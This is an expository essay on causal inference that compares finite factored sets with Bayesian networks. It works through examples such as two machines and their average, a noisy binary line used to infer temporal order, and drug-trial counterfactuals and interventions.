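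Two graphs together can capture independences that no single graph can. Verma and Pearl build a graph by putting the variables in order and giving each one, as parents, a set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the other earlier ones. For Z, both {Y} and {X₁, X₂} qualify. Choosing {Y} gives the obvious graph, while choosing {X₁, X₂} replaces Y → Z with arrows from the two bits to Z, which separates Y from Z given the bits. Verma and Pearl prove that the graphs from all possible orders and choices jointly form a perfect map, if we count an independence whenever at least one graph implies it. For the machines, these two graphs suffice. In general the collection can be large, because there are up to n! · 2^(n(n−1)/2) ways to build a graph on n variables, or 1,536 for four.

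### Marking a node as deterministic

Another remedy is to keep one graph and mark Y as a deterministic function of its parents. Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl published a test for such graphs in 1990 and called it D-separation, with a capital D. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, shows that it amounts to two steps:

- Start with the variables we know. Add every deterministic node whose parents are all in the set, and repeat until there is nothing to add.
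- Apply d-separation with this larger set, and treat a path as blocked if either of its ends is in the set.

By this definition, D-separation covers the average, although Garrabrant and colleagues write that even D-separation does not. If we know the bits, the first step adds Y. The second step then blocks the path Y → Z because Y is one of its ends. D-separation gives the right answer for all disjoint groups of these four variables.

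D-separation misses an independence if we add a lamp W to the example that shows whether the second machine is running but is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who knows X₁ and Y can calculate X₂ as 2Y − X₁, so the lamp gives them no new information about X₂. Histories capture this independence, because X₂ has an empty history given X₁ and Y. But the first step of D-separation only goes from parents to children, and X₂ is a parent of Y. The step therefore never adds X₂ to the known variables, and the path X₂ → W stays open.

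Redrawing the arrows doesn't solve this. By the same path-following argument as before, a graph can match the independence of X₂ and the lamp only if X₂ is a deterministic child of X₁ and Y, and it can match the independence of Y and the gauge only if Y is a deterministic child of X₁ and X₂. Matching both would require arrows in both directions between X₂ and Y, which would form a cycle. A factored set model doesn't require choosing between them, because "the bits determine Y" and "Y and one bit determine the other" are both facts about the same functions.

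### Six axioms

Intersection is one of six rules that Garrabrant and colleagues use to compare the three notions of independence. In the table, X ⊥ Y means that X is independent of Y. Each rule also applies when every statement in it is conditioned on the same further variable.

| Axiom | Rule | Probability | d-separation | Structural independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If X ⊥ Y, then Y ⊥ X | yes | yes | yes |
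| Decomposition | If X ⊥ (Y, Z), then X ⊥ Y | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak union | If X ⊥ (Y, Z), then X ⊥ Z given Y | yes | yes | yes |
| Contraction | If X ⊥ Y, and X ⊥ Z given Y, then X ⊥ (Y, Z) | yes | yes | yes |
| Intersection | If X ⊥ Y given Z, and X ⊥ Z given Y, then X ⊥ (Y, Z) | no | yes | no |
| Composition | If X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ Z, then X ⊥ (Y, Z) | no | yes | yes |

A relation that obeys the first four rules is a semigraphoid, and one that also obeys intersection is a graphoid. The first four rules also hold outside probability. Verma and Pearl note that a kind of dependency between database columns obeys them, and they prove that d-separation gives only correct conclusions for any semigraphoid when one builds the graph as described above.

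Structural independence differs from probabilistic independence only on composition. Garrabrant and colleagues explain this with a secret message. Let X be the message, Y a string of random bits of the same length, and Z the encrypted message, which has a 1 wherever X and Y differ. Neither Y nor Z alone gives any information about X, but together they reveal it completely, so probabilistic independence violates composition. Structural independence doesn't, because variables that share a source of randomness are structurally dependent even if neither gives information about the other. X and Z share one, since the history of Z contains that of X.

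### The published counterexample

Garrabrant and colleagues prove in their Proposition 5.8 that the reverse translation can fail, because a distribution can have a factored set model as a perfect map even though no graph is one. Their proof uses a single factor with the values 0, 1 and 2 rather than the average. The variable X₁ is the factor's value, and X₂ records whether that value is above 0.

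Since X₁ determines X₂, the variable X₂ is independent of itself given X₁. This sounds odd, but it follows from the definition, because a variable that can take only one value is independent of everything, including itself. The histories match, since X₂ has an empty history given X₁. In a graph, by contrast, a node is never d-separated from itself unless we condition on that very node. (The proof allows any distribution over the three values, but it needs all three to have positive probability. If 0 never occurs, for example, X₂ is constant and so independent of X₁, although their histories overlap.)

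The example works only if the definition of a perfect map includes independence statements about a variable and itself, which the usual definition doesn't. Verma and Pearl use disjoint sets of variables throughout, and so do Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines when they define when a distribution is faithful to a graph in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. With disjoint sets, the only thing to check is whether X₁ and X₂ are independent. They aren't, so the graph X₁ → X₂ is a perfect map.

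The average is a better counterexample because its two independences involve disjoint sets. Garrabrant and colleagues mention it at the end of their proof as a more complex case with no suitable graph. But the proposition also requires the factored set model to be a perfect map, and they don't check this for the average.

The check is short. Four variables form six pairs, and for each pair there are four sets of other variables that we might know, which makes 24 cases. The histories are disjoint in six of them:

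- X₁ and X₂, with nothing known
- X₁ and Z, given Y or given Y and X₂
- X₂ and Z, given Y or given Y and X₁
- Y and Z, given both bits

In the other 18 cases the variables are dependent, because for some value of what we know, two values are each possible but can't occur together. If Z = 1/2, for instance, either machine may be running, but not both. This holds whatever the exact probabilities are, as long as each factor gives positive probability to both of its values. The result extends to larger groups of variables. By composition, two groups with overlapping histories contain a pair with overlapping histories, and if that pair is dependent, so are the groups. The factored set model is therefore a perfect map, and Proposition 5.8 also holds under the usual definition.

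### Drawing the factors as hidden causes

We can still turn any factored set model into a valid graph by drawing each factor as an unobserved root node, with an arrow to every variable whose history contains it. In the machine example, factor 1 has arrows to X₁, Y and Z, factor 2 has arrows to X₂, Y and Z, and factor n has an arrow only to Z. Each observed variable is then a deterministic function of its parents.

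Every independence that this graph implies is correct. Before we condition on any variable, it also implies all the structural independences, since two variables are d-separated exactly when they have no factor in common. It does much worse once we condition on a variable, because no arrow leaves an observed variable. An observed variable in the middle of a path is therefore always a collider, and conditioning on it can open the path but never block it.

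The graph therefore misses both of the independences that made the average interesting. D-separation doesn't recover them, because the hidden factors are parents and the first step only adds children. Even a model that came from a graph can lose an independence this way. If we translate the chain from rain to wet to slippery into five coins and then draw the coins as hidden roots, rain and slipperiness share the coin a, so knowing that the pavement is wet no longer separates them.

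A rougher translation ignores the functions and records only which groups of variables share a factor. The machines have three factors, which give the groups {X₁, Y, Z}, {X₂, Y, Z} and {Z}. We translate such a list into graphs by keeping every graph in which each listed group has a member with directed paths to all the others that stay inside the group. We translate back by listing every group that passes this test in all the graphs we kept.

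This round trip loses two pieces of information. The first loss is which variables had private factors, because a group with one member passes the test trivially and so every variable gets one. For the machines, the shared groups are unchanged, but Y now has a source of randomness that neither bit has, so it's no longer their average. The second loss is whether three variables have a common factor when each pair of them already shares one. Leaving private factors aside, three variables have 2⁴ = 16 possible lists, and 15 remain distinct after the round trip.

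The step from lists to graphs can also introduce false independences. Suppose that three thermometers measure the same room, each with its own random error. They all share the factor for the room's temperature, so the graphs we keep include a chain from the first reading to the second to the third. This chain wrongly implies that the first and third readings are independent given the second. Even when we know the second reading, the third still improves our estimate of the temperature, and so of the first reading. To work out conditional independences, we need to know how the variables depend on their factors as well as which histories overlap.

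### Three bits that defeat both

Some distributions have no perfect map of either kind. One example has two fair coin tosses, A and B, each recorded as 0 or 1, and a third bit, C, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The possible outcomes for A, B and C are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability 1/4. Any two of the bits are independent of each other but together determine the third.

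In a perfect map, A would be structurally independent of B and of C. By composition, it would then be structurally independent of the pair (B, C), and so statistically independent of the pair, which is impossible because B and C determine A. The same argument shows that no graph can be a perfect map, because d-separation also obeys composition.

A factored set model with one factor for A and one for B can reproduce the distribution, but in this model C is independent of each coin only because the coins are fair. That is correct if A and B are real coins and we calculate C from them. But the distribution is the same whichever bit we calculate from the other two, so three such models fit it equally well, and the structure of each implies only one of the three independences.

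### Two models joined by a map

Causal abstraction, a rival approach, puts the average and its parts in separate models, with a map from the states of the detailed model to the states of the simpler one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop it in *Causal Abstraction*, mainly to explain neural networks in terms of simpler algorithms. (This is Atticus Geiger, not the Dan Geiger of D-separation.)

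The detailed model of the machines contains the two bits, the error and the gauge. The simpler model replaces the bits with their average, so the map sends both 01 and 10 to 1/2. The simpler model is accurate if changing the bits and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then changing the average. This condition holds here because the gauge responds only to the average. If the gauge gave the first machine more weight than the second, 01 and 10 would produce different readings, so setting the average to 1/2 would have no definite effect.

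Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to high-level quantities spread across overlapping sets of low-level variables, as concepts in a neural network often are. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that causal abstraction keeps its models separate because one graph can't properly include variables that determine each other. Keeping them separate lets each remain an ordinary causal model, but then neither can express that Y is independent of Z given the bits, since the detailed model has no Y and the simpler one has no bits.

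## Two binary variables and the direction of causation

No factored set model has the right independences for two fair coins and a bit that records whether they differ. There is such a model for biased coins, and Garrabrant uses it to work out which of two variables comes first, using only their joint distribution.

Suppose a sender transmits a bit X, which is 1 with probability 0.3, over a noisy line. The line flips the bit with probability 0.2, whatever its value. Let V be 1 if the line flips the bit and 0 otherwise. The receiver gets Y = X XOR V.

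| X | V | Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |

Our data consist only of X and Y, and XY is 00, 01, 10 or 11 with probabilities 0.56, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.24 respectively. We can still calculate V, because it is 1 exactly when X and Y differ.

### Two graphs for one table

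The graphs X → Y and Y → X both reproduce these probabilities:

| Graph | First bit is 1 | Second bit is 1, if the first is 0 | Second bit is 1, if the first is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Y → X | 0.38 | 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 0.097 | 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.632 |

This works for any distribution over two bits, since P(x, y) equals both P(x) · P(y | x) and P(y) · P(x | y). A programmer could draw Y first and then X, using the second row, and the output would be indistinguishable from the noisy line's. A hidden common cause of X and Y could also produce the same distribution.

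Pearl's methods therefore need a third variable before they can infer a direction. In a talk transcribed on the forum LessWrong, Garrabrant argued that we already have one in X XOR Y, which is V. X is independent of V because the line flips zeros and ones equally often. Y is not independent of V, since V is 1 with probability 0.097 when Y = 0 and 0.368 when Y = 1.

If we add V as a node, d-separation gives the same direction. X and V are independent, but each depends on Y, and the only graph on these three nodes with exactly that pattern is the collider X → Y ← V. So the dispute is largely about whether to treat V as a variable.

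### Why X comes before Y

Garrabrant's proof covers every factored set model in which X and V are structurally independent and V is not constant, regardless of how many hidden factors the model has.

1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in the history of X is in the history of Y or the history of V.
2. The histories of X and V have no factor in common, so the whole history of X is in the history of Y.
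3. X and Y together determine V, so by the same argument the whole history of V is in the history of Y.
4. V is not constant, so its history contains at least one factor. This factor is in the history of Y but not in that of X, so X comes strictly before Y.

(The published proof has a slip in the first step, where it writes the intersection of the histories of Y and V instead of their union.)

The simplest such model has one factor for X and one for V, and the history of Y contains both. It is a perfect map for all 15 variables that we can define on the two bits, one for each way of grouping the four outcomes. Two non-constant variables can be independent only if every value of one can occur with every value of the other. With four outcomes, this leaves only pairs from X, Y and V, and of these only X and V are independent. Once we know the value of any non-constant variable, at most three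 outcomes remain, which is too few for two variables that still vary to be independent.

Garrabrant also sees the result as a way to find natural concepts. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and either blue or green. Following a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, we can define "grue" to mean green and 0, or blue and 1. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "blue" could define our digits from them, so there is no purely logical reason to prefer our vocabulary. But if digit and colour are independent, and neither is independent of grueness, the proof shows that both come before grueness.

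A second example in the 2021 paper adds a third bit, Z. The receiver forwards Y over another noisy line, which delivers Z. The only independence among X, Y and Z is that X is independent of Z given Y. This independence fits the chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain, and the fork X ← Y → Z. Garrabrant adds that V is independent of X, and that V is independent of Z given Y but not otherwise. Every factored set model that is consistent with all these facts puts X before Y and Y before Z.

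### What the standard translation leaves out

The recipe for translating a Bayesian network turns X → Y into three coins. Coin a determines X, b₀ determines Y if X = 0, and b₁ determines Y if X = 1. In this model, V equals b₀ when a = 0 and the opposite of b₁ when a = 1.

| Variable | History with factors X and V | History with three coins |
|---|---|---|
| X | {X} | {a} |
| V | {V} | {a, b₀, b₁} |
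| Y | {X, V} | {a, b₀, b₁} |

The three-coin model reproduces the probabilities when the coins a, b₀ and b₁ have biases of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8. But X and V both depend on coin a, so they are not structurally independent. The line flips a 0 when b₀ lands 1, and it flips a 1 when b₁ lands 0. As long as both values of X occur, X and V are independent only if the error rates for 0 and 1 are equal. If the bias of b₁ rises from 0.8 to 0.81, the error rates become 0.2 and 0.19, and X and V become dependent.

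This does not contradict the theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues that the translation preserves d-separation, because that theorem is about nodes and V is a function of nodes. The translation keeps the independences among nodes that the graph implies, but it can lose an independence between a node and a function of nodes.

No other graph containing X and Y as nodes would help, even with hidden variables, because X and V would still have at least one coin in common. In the translation of any such graph, X has its own coins. Suppose all of Y's coins show the same value, so that Y takes that value whatever the other variables are. Flipping the coin that currently determines X then changes X but not Y, so it also changes V.

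In the three-coin model X still comes before Y, but only because we started from X → Y. If we translate Y → X instead, we get another three-coin model that fits the same data, in which Y comes before X. Garrabrant's proof doesn't rule out either model as a source of the data. It applies only if we also require the independence of X and V to be structural, and neither model meets that requirement.

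The difference also shows up in the number of free probabilities. The three-coin model has three, enough to produce any table for two bits. The model with factors X and V has two, so it can produce only some tables, namely those in which

P(00) · P(10) = P(01) · P(11)

where the first digit is X and the second is Y. Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens list this equation among their tests for two-bit mechanisms in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry* (2015). Our table passes, since 0.56 × 0.06 and 0.14 × 0.24 are both 0.0336. With X and Y exchanged it fails, since 0.56 × 0.14 is 0.0784 and 0.06 × 0.24 is 0.0144. Garrabrant suggests that similar constraints could reveal the order of variables even in distributions with no independences to work from.

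### Which coincidences to rule out

Pearl's methods also assume faithfulness, which means that the nodes have no independences beyond those the graph implies. Our table is faithful to both X → Y and Y → X, because its two nodes are dependent. Garrabrant needs a stronger assumption, general position, which also rules out accidental independences among variables that are functions of the nodes. Two bits give 15 such variables, and three bits give 4,140.

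The usual defence of faithfulness is that a violation requires the probabilities to balance exactly, which has probability zero if we draw them at random from a continuous distribution. This doesn't favour X → Y over Y → X, because both graphs require an exact balance for X and V to be independent. The three probabilities of Y → X must satisfy 0.38² × 0.632 × 0.368 = 0.62² × 0.097 × 0.903, and the two error rates of X → Y must be equal. If we draw all three probabilities at random, neither graph will produce the independence.

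So the argument favours the model with factors X and V over both graphs, but only if we already thought that model plausible. For a noisy line we probably did, because we can easily imagine interference that doesn't depend on the value of the bit it affects. In other cases the model is much less natural.

In the discussion of the talk, a commenter called cousin_it gave the example of owning a car on Monday (X) and on Tuesday (Y). If people without a car are more likely to buy one than owners are to lose theirs, then X is not independent of whether anything changed, although Monday plainly comes first. Garrabrant correctly replied that the independence implies the order but the converse does not hold. But cousin_it's main question was why this independence should count as structure when other numerical coincidences do not. Garrabrant answered that general position is always relative to a kind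 of model, such as a graph or a factored set. This seems right to me, and it means that we cannot choose the kind of model from the data alone.

Probabilities of exactly 1/2 cause a more concrete problem. Let X be whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether they are older than the median. Both have probability 1/2, so each is independent of whether X and Y differ, however strongly height and age are related. The proof therefore puts height before age when applied to X and age before height when applied to Y.

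The noisy line has the same problem if the sender's bit is fair. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and V is independent of Y as well as of X. The table is still faithful to X → Y, but no factored set model can make both independences structural because, as with the two fair coins, X and Y together determine V.

In reply, Garrabrant proposed avoiding probabilities of 1/2 in the present theory and extending it later with symmetric factored sets. These would come with a set of allowed swaps, which must leave the probabilities unchanged. Swapping the values of one factor would represent a fair coin, and swapping whole factors would represent repeated draws from the same unknown distribution. For the fair sender, we would allow swapping the values of X. This swap flips Y and leaves V unchanged, so Y must be 1 with probability 1/2 whatever V is, which makes Y and V independent.

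Garrabrant acknowledged that, with this extension, two variables could be independent because of a symmetry even though their histories overlap. The fundamental theorem would then no longer apply as it stands. In the three-coin model, if we allow b₀ and b₁ to be swapped with their values reversed, the two error rates must be equal, so X and V are independent despite sharing a coin. The second step of the proof needs disjoint histories, which we could no longer infer from independence.

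The proof requires X and V to be exactly independent, which no finite sample can establish. After 1,000 transmissions, for example, the standard error of the difference between the two error rates is about 0.028, so we could not reliably distinguish equal rates from rates that differ by 0.05. We could easily tell from the same data that Y depends on V, where the gap is 0.27.

### Coming before and causing

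Even if we assume general position, "X comes before Y" does not mean that changing X would change Y. In another of cousin_it's examples, Alice learns the contents of three envelopes and Bob learns the contents of ten, including those three. Alice's knowledge has the smaller history, so it comes strictly before Bob's. This is true whether Alice opens the three envelopes and tells Bob, or Bob opens all ten and tells Alice about three.

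The same can happen with our bits if a technician reads X and V, writes down Y, and only then writes down a copy of X for us. The copy comes before Y in structural time, but altering it would not affect Y. Garrabrant partly agreed with the criticism and gave it as one reason for speaking of time rather than causality. In a factored set, a variable is only the information it contains, so X and a perfect copy of X are the same variable.

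When cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from the order, Garrabrant began, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." One suggestion was that anything useless for learning about Y, meaning structurally independent of it, is also useless for learning about X. Another was that X has a path to Y in any graph that contains both, has no deterministic relationships, and has no accidental independences, even among functions of its nodes. The second suggestion is only vacuously true for our two bits. No such graph exists, because, as we saw, no graph with X and Y as nodes makes X and V structurally independent.

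### Can an algorithm find the order?

The proof for two bits takes four steps, but larger cases need a general method. Given a finite set of outcomes and a list of which variables are independent or dependent, we want to know whether X comes before Y in every factored set model that fits the list. In 2021, Garrabrant left open whether any algorithm can always answer this.

If the order does not follow, we can find that out by checking larger and larger models until one violates it. If it does follow, this search never finds a violation, so we need to know when to stop. Garrabrant pointed out in the discussion that a sufficient size limit must exist, because for a fixed set of outcomes there are only finitely many combinations of facts about which histories overlap. But this argument does not give us a way to calculate the limit.

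Mayer later replied to the forum question *using finite factored sets for causal representation*, announcing work in progress on the "decidability of finite temporal inference" and expecting to publish it within about a month. Mayer's subsequent posts include work on structural independence and infinite factored sets, but none of the listed titles refers to decidability. The announcement doesn't include a proof, so I would still treat the question as unsettled.

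For a single graph, d-separation tests an independence in time proportional to the number of arrows. The related problem for two graphs is undecidable. Li (2024), in *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies*, proved that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of graphs, whether an independence follows when both hold. Two graphs can together imply an independence that neither implies alone. For example, X → Y → Z implies that X is independent of Z given Y, and X → Z ← Y implies that X is independent of Y. Together they imply that X is independent of Z.

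This result does not settle Garrabrant's question. Li's variables can have any finite number of values, so an algorithm would have to consider arbitrarily large distributions. In Garrabrant's question, the set of outcomes is fixed in advance, and only the hidden part of the model can grow.

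## Interventions and counterfactuals in a drug trial

A trial gives each patient either a drug or nothing, depending on the toss of a fair coin. X is 1 for treated patients, and Y is 1 for patients who recover. Half of the patients in each arm recover.

Two different drugs fit these results. One does nothing, and half of the patients recover with or without it. The other reverses everyone's outcome, so it cures the patients who would have stayed ill and harms those who would have recovered. Both give the same causal Bayesian network, X → Y with 0.5 in every row of its tables. Interventions don't distinguish them either, because half of the patients recover whether we treat everyone or no one. But the probability that the drug would have helped an untreated patient who did not recover is 0 for the useless drug and 1 for the reversing drug.

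Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, illustrate the same situation with a bet on a fair coin. We win with probability 1/2 whether we bet on heads or tails, so an influence diagram needs no arrow from the bet to winning. Yet on any given toss, changing the bet changes whether we win. They therefore define causes by whether choosing differently would change a variable in some possible state of the world. By this definition, the reversing drug affects recovery and the useless drug does not.

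### Separate coins for separate treatments

The standard translation gives three coins: x for the treatment, y₀ for recovery without it and y₁ for recovery with it. Our patient has x = 0 and y₀ = 0. To see what treatment would have done, we change x to 1 and leave y₀ and y₁ unchanged. Recovery then depends on y₁, which is independent of x and y₀, so the probability that the patient would have recovered is 0.5.

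| Type of patient | Useless drug | Reversing drug | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Recovers only if treated | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Recovers only if untreated | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Never recovers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Answer for our patient | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The translation has added an assumption that the network did not contain, namely that a patient's outcomes under different treatments are independent. This is called cross-world independence because at most one of the two outcomes happens. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) treats it as one end of a scale. At the other end, worlds are synchronised, meaning that an event in one world happens exactly when a matching event happens in the other. Both drugs are at that end. For the reversing drug, recovery in one world matches illness in the other.

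In *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, Galhotra and Halpern (2024) distinguish two assumptions. The first is that the mechanisms of different variables are independent, which d-separation needs. The second is that a single variable's outcomes for different settings of its parents are independent. In a factored set, the first is about coins in different blocks and the second about coins in the same block. They adopt both, which gives every counterfactual a single probability. They consider the second appropriate when we can observe all of a variable's parents, including background causes, and these screen it off from everything else.

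Keeping the coins as they landed also avoids an error that Galhotra and Halpern describe in a procedure from Pearl's textbook. The procedure updates only the network's root nodes on the evidence, then recomputes the other nodes from the tables. Suppose we ask whether our untreated patient would have recovered if left untreated. The answer has to be 0, because the patient did not recover, but updating X and then using the table for Y gives 0.5. The factored set gives 0 because y₀ has already landed 0 and keeps that value.

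*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) defends the same independence with a construction that matches the standard translation, which uses one independent variable for each setting of a node's parents. The defence applies only to models that list every cause of each variable. Any randomness left in such a model is real chance, and nothing connects its possible outcomes in different circumstances. Beckers finds earlier versions of the idea in work from 2000 by Philip Dawid and by James Robins and Sander Greenland.

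A newer example that Beckers takes from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil involves two guns, one with six chambers and one with seven, each containing one bullet. Somebody picks a gun, spins it and fires. A person who survives the first gun would have had a 1/7 chance of dying with the second, since surviving one spin tells us nothing about another. (Beckers calls 1/6 and 1/7 the chances of survival, but they are the chances of death.)

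Our two drugs are different because a trait that the network omits determines each patient's outcome. Suppose we add a node T for whether the patient would recover untreated. Then Y equals T for the useless drug and T XOR X for the reversing drug. The standard translation now has four coins for Y, one for each combination of treatment and trait, and each coin has a fixed result. Our patient has T = 0, so the model gives the correct answers, 0 for the useless drug and 1 for the reversing drug. The mistake was to assume cross-world independence in a model that omitted a cause.

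Pearl assumes that we can always find such a trait, at least in principle. Beckers disagrees. Suppose Y is the number rolled on a die, and our model includes only whether the roll was a six. If it was not, Y is random. To make Y deterministic, we could add a variable that picks one of the other five numbers. But this variable would also take different values when the roll is a six, and those values would have to describe different kinds of six, but there is only one kind. The argument depends on Beckers's requirement that every value of one variable can occur with every value of another. Without it, we could add the number rolled as a variable.

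### One factor for the whole response

We can leave the counterfactual undetermined by combining y₀ and y₁ into a single factor r with four values, one for each type of patient in the table. The 1994 paper *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013) calls this a response-function variable, since each value specifies how recovery responds to treatment. As separate factors, y₀ and y₁ would have to be independent, but r can have any distribution over the four types, so the model can represent both drugs.

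As we saw with the chain, gluing coins together does not change the structural independences among the nodes. The two models differ only in independences that involve variables other than the nodes. "Recovers if untreated" and "recovers if treated" have the histories {y₀} and {y₁} in one model, but both have the history {r} in the other.

The trial still limits what r can be. Let p be the recovery rate with treatment and q the rate without it. If h is the share of patients who recover only if treated, the answer for our patient is h / (1 − q). The share h must be at least the larger of 0 and p − q, and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q. With p = q = 0.5, h can be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the answer can be anything from 0 to 1.

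Other data are more informative. In Balke and Pearl's example, Bob attends 90% of the parties that Ann attends and 10% of the others, so p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. Both missed the last party. The probability that Bob would have gone if Ann had is between 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89, and 1. It is 1 if Bob misses Ann's parties only when he is angry with her, in which case he does the opposite of what she does. If he misses them only when he is ill, Balke and Pearl give 90%, but the exact answer is 8/9, because Bob's absence is evidence of illness. The probability is exactly 90% if independent coins decide what he does when Ann goes and what he does when she doesn't.

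An assumption about mechanisms can determine the answer. If the drug never harms anyone, then h = p − q. In our trial p − q is 0, so under this assumption the drug is useless.

Decision analysts also needed this device to calculate the value of information, which is how much the best expected utility rises if we can observe something before deciding. We cannot observe whether a patient recovers before deciding on the treatment, because recovery depends on that decision. But a test might reveal the patient's type, which the decision does not affect. Heckerman and Shachter call the type a mapping variable and credit Ronald Howard with an influence diagram that includes such variables, known as Howard canonical form. In their more general canonical form, every chance node that the decisions can affect is a deterministic descendant of a decision, so all the uncertainty is in nodes that the decisions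 do not affect.

Suppose a doctor can learn each patient's type before deciding whether to treat. For the useless drug, the recovery rate stays at 0.5. For the reversing drug, it rises to 1, since the doctor can treat exactly the patients who need it. For three fair coins, it rises to 0.75, because the only patients who don't recover are those who wouldn't recover with or without the drug. A perfect test therefore adds 0, 0.5 or 0.25 recoveries per patient, although all three models have the same causal Bayesian network. The network doesn't determine the test's value, even though it is enough for choosing a treatment without the test.

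### A hidden common cause as a shared factor

Now patients choose their own treatment. Half have a mild illness and half a severe one. Those with the mild illness take the drug with probability 0.8 and recover with probability 0.8, while both probabilities are 0.2 for those with the severe one. The drug has no effect on recovery. Among patients who take it, the recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, but if we gave it to everyone, the rate would be 0.5.

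The factored set has a factor s for severity, two coins for treatment and four for recovery. The coin x₀ determines whether the patient takes the drug if the illness is mild, and x₁ if it is severe. The subscripts of the recovery coins give severity and then treatment, so y₀₁ is for a patient with a mild illness who takes the drug, and y₁₀ is for a patient with a severe illness who does not. The histories of X and Y both contain s, and s affects Y even when we hold X fixed. To hide the common cause, we keep the same factored set and change only the map to observations, so that it includes X and Y but not severity.

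Balke and Pearl handle a hidden cause by letting the response functions of two variables, X and Y, depend on each other. Factors are always independent, so in a factored set this dependence has to come from a factor that X and Y share. A separate factor for the common cause provides the dependence and keeps X strictly before Y. Putting both response functions into one large factor would allow any dependence between them, but it would lose this order because X and Y would have the same history.

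There are also intermediate options. In an example from Heckerman and Shachter, a doctor recommends a treatment or advises against it, the patient takes it or not, and the patient is cured or not. A gene with two variants influences both the patient's response to the recommendation and the response to the treatment. We can factor the model in at least three ways, treating the recommendation as a decision with no probability:

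| Factors besides the gene | Free probabilities |
|---|---|
| Eight coins, one for each row of the two tables | 9 |
| Four response functions, one for each variable and gene variant | 13 |
| Two response functions, one for each variable | 31 |

Heckerman and Shachter give the last two counts. We get the middle row by applying the standard translation to their canonical form, with the mapping variables as nodes. All three models have 512 elements. In each successive row, more of a patient's possible outcomes can depend on one another, but the probabilities of the nodes stay the same.

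### Setting a variable

We set a node from outside by fixing every factor in its block. Setting recovery to 1 in the original trial means fixing both y₀ and y₁ at 1. Y is then 1 whatever X is, while x remains a fair coin. With a response function, we fix r at "always recovers".

This works for any network, with either translation. When all of a node's coins show the same value, the node has that value whatever values its parents have. Every other coin keeps its probabilities, so every other node keeps its table. This is the rule for an intervention in a causal Bayesian network.

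We can recover the blocks from the histories if we know which variables are the nodes. A node's block is its history minus the histories of its ancestors, which are the nodes strictly before it. In the three-coin model, Y has the history {x, y₀, y₁} and X has the history {x}, so Y's block is {y₀, y₁}.

This calculation can fail if we do not count a hidden cause as a node. Suppose we name only X and Y in the model with severity. No named node comes before X, so the calculation gives {s, x₀, x₁} as the block for X. Fixing all of these would change how ill the patient is as well as the treatment. If we also name severity, we get the correct block, {x₀, x₁}, even if nobody can observe severity.

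Setting Y while leaving X alone can also be impossible in a factored set that did not come from a graph. The smallest model of the reversing drug has the right probabilities and two factors, X and V, with Y = X XOR V. Removing the history of X from that of Y leaves {V}, but no value of V makes every patient recover, since only treated patients recover if V = 0 and only untreated patients recover if V = 1.

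The two-factor model supports the objection that factored sets have no do-operator, at least for a factored set on its own. The argument is that intervening takes us to causally impossible worlds, and a factored set contains only possible ones. The standard translation, however, includes the worlds we need. Making everyone take the drug corresponds to the elements with x₀ = x₁ = 1, which describe patients who would take it whether their illness was mild or severe. These patients make up 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the population. If severe patients never took the drug, these elements would have probability zero but would still be in the set.

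Conditioning on these elements gives the correct effect of the intervention. If we learn only that a patient took the drug, the illness is probably mild, and the probability of recovery is 0.68. Learning that the patient would have taken it whether the illness was mild or severe tells us nothing about severity, so the probability of recovery is 0.5. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues more generally that probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities of a certain kind. Here the condition, which must have positive probability, is that all the coins in a block show the chosen value.

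A real action corresponds to fixing a variable's block only if the action affects everything else through that variable. Heckerman and Shachter give the example of a doctor who administers a drug without the patient's knowledge. This sets only the treatment if the drug works chemically, but if the drug works only as a placebo, the secrecy itself affects recovery.

### Counterfactable events

Garrabrant has a more general way to change an event in a factored set. We take the actual element and replace every factor in the event's history with the corresponding factor from some element where the event happens, leaving the other factors as they are. In the 2021 paper, Garrabrant calls this operation for combining two elements a chimera function.

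The result may depend on which element we borrow from. For example, we might ask what would have happened if a patient with a severe case who did not take the drug had taken it. The history of "takes the drug" is {s, x₀, x₁}, so we replace severity along with the treatment coins. Recovery becomes likely if we borrow these factors from a patient with a mild case, but not if we borrow them from one with a severe case.

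Garrabrant calls an event counterfactable relative to the things we care about when this problem does not arise for them. Formally, those things must be structurally independent, given the event, of every variable that comes no later than the event. "Takes the drug" is not counterfactable relative to recovery, because severity still matters once we know the patient took it. "Would take the drug whether mild or severe" is counterfactable relative to anything, because it fixes both coins in its history, {x₀, x₁}.

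Changing a counterfactable event can still differ from graph surgery, the usual procedure of cutting the arrows into a variable and setting its value. Suppose returning to work depends only on recovery, so that recovery is counterfactable relative to returning to work. Garrabrant's operation replaces all seven factors in the history of Y, including the patient's severity and treatment coins, while surgery changes only the recovery coins. Both methods give the same prediction about returning to work, but they can give different answers about how ill the patient was. If we also care about severity, recovery is no longer counterfactable.

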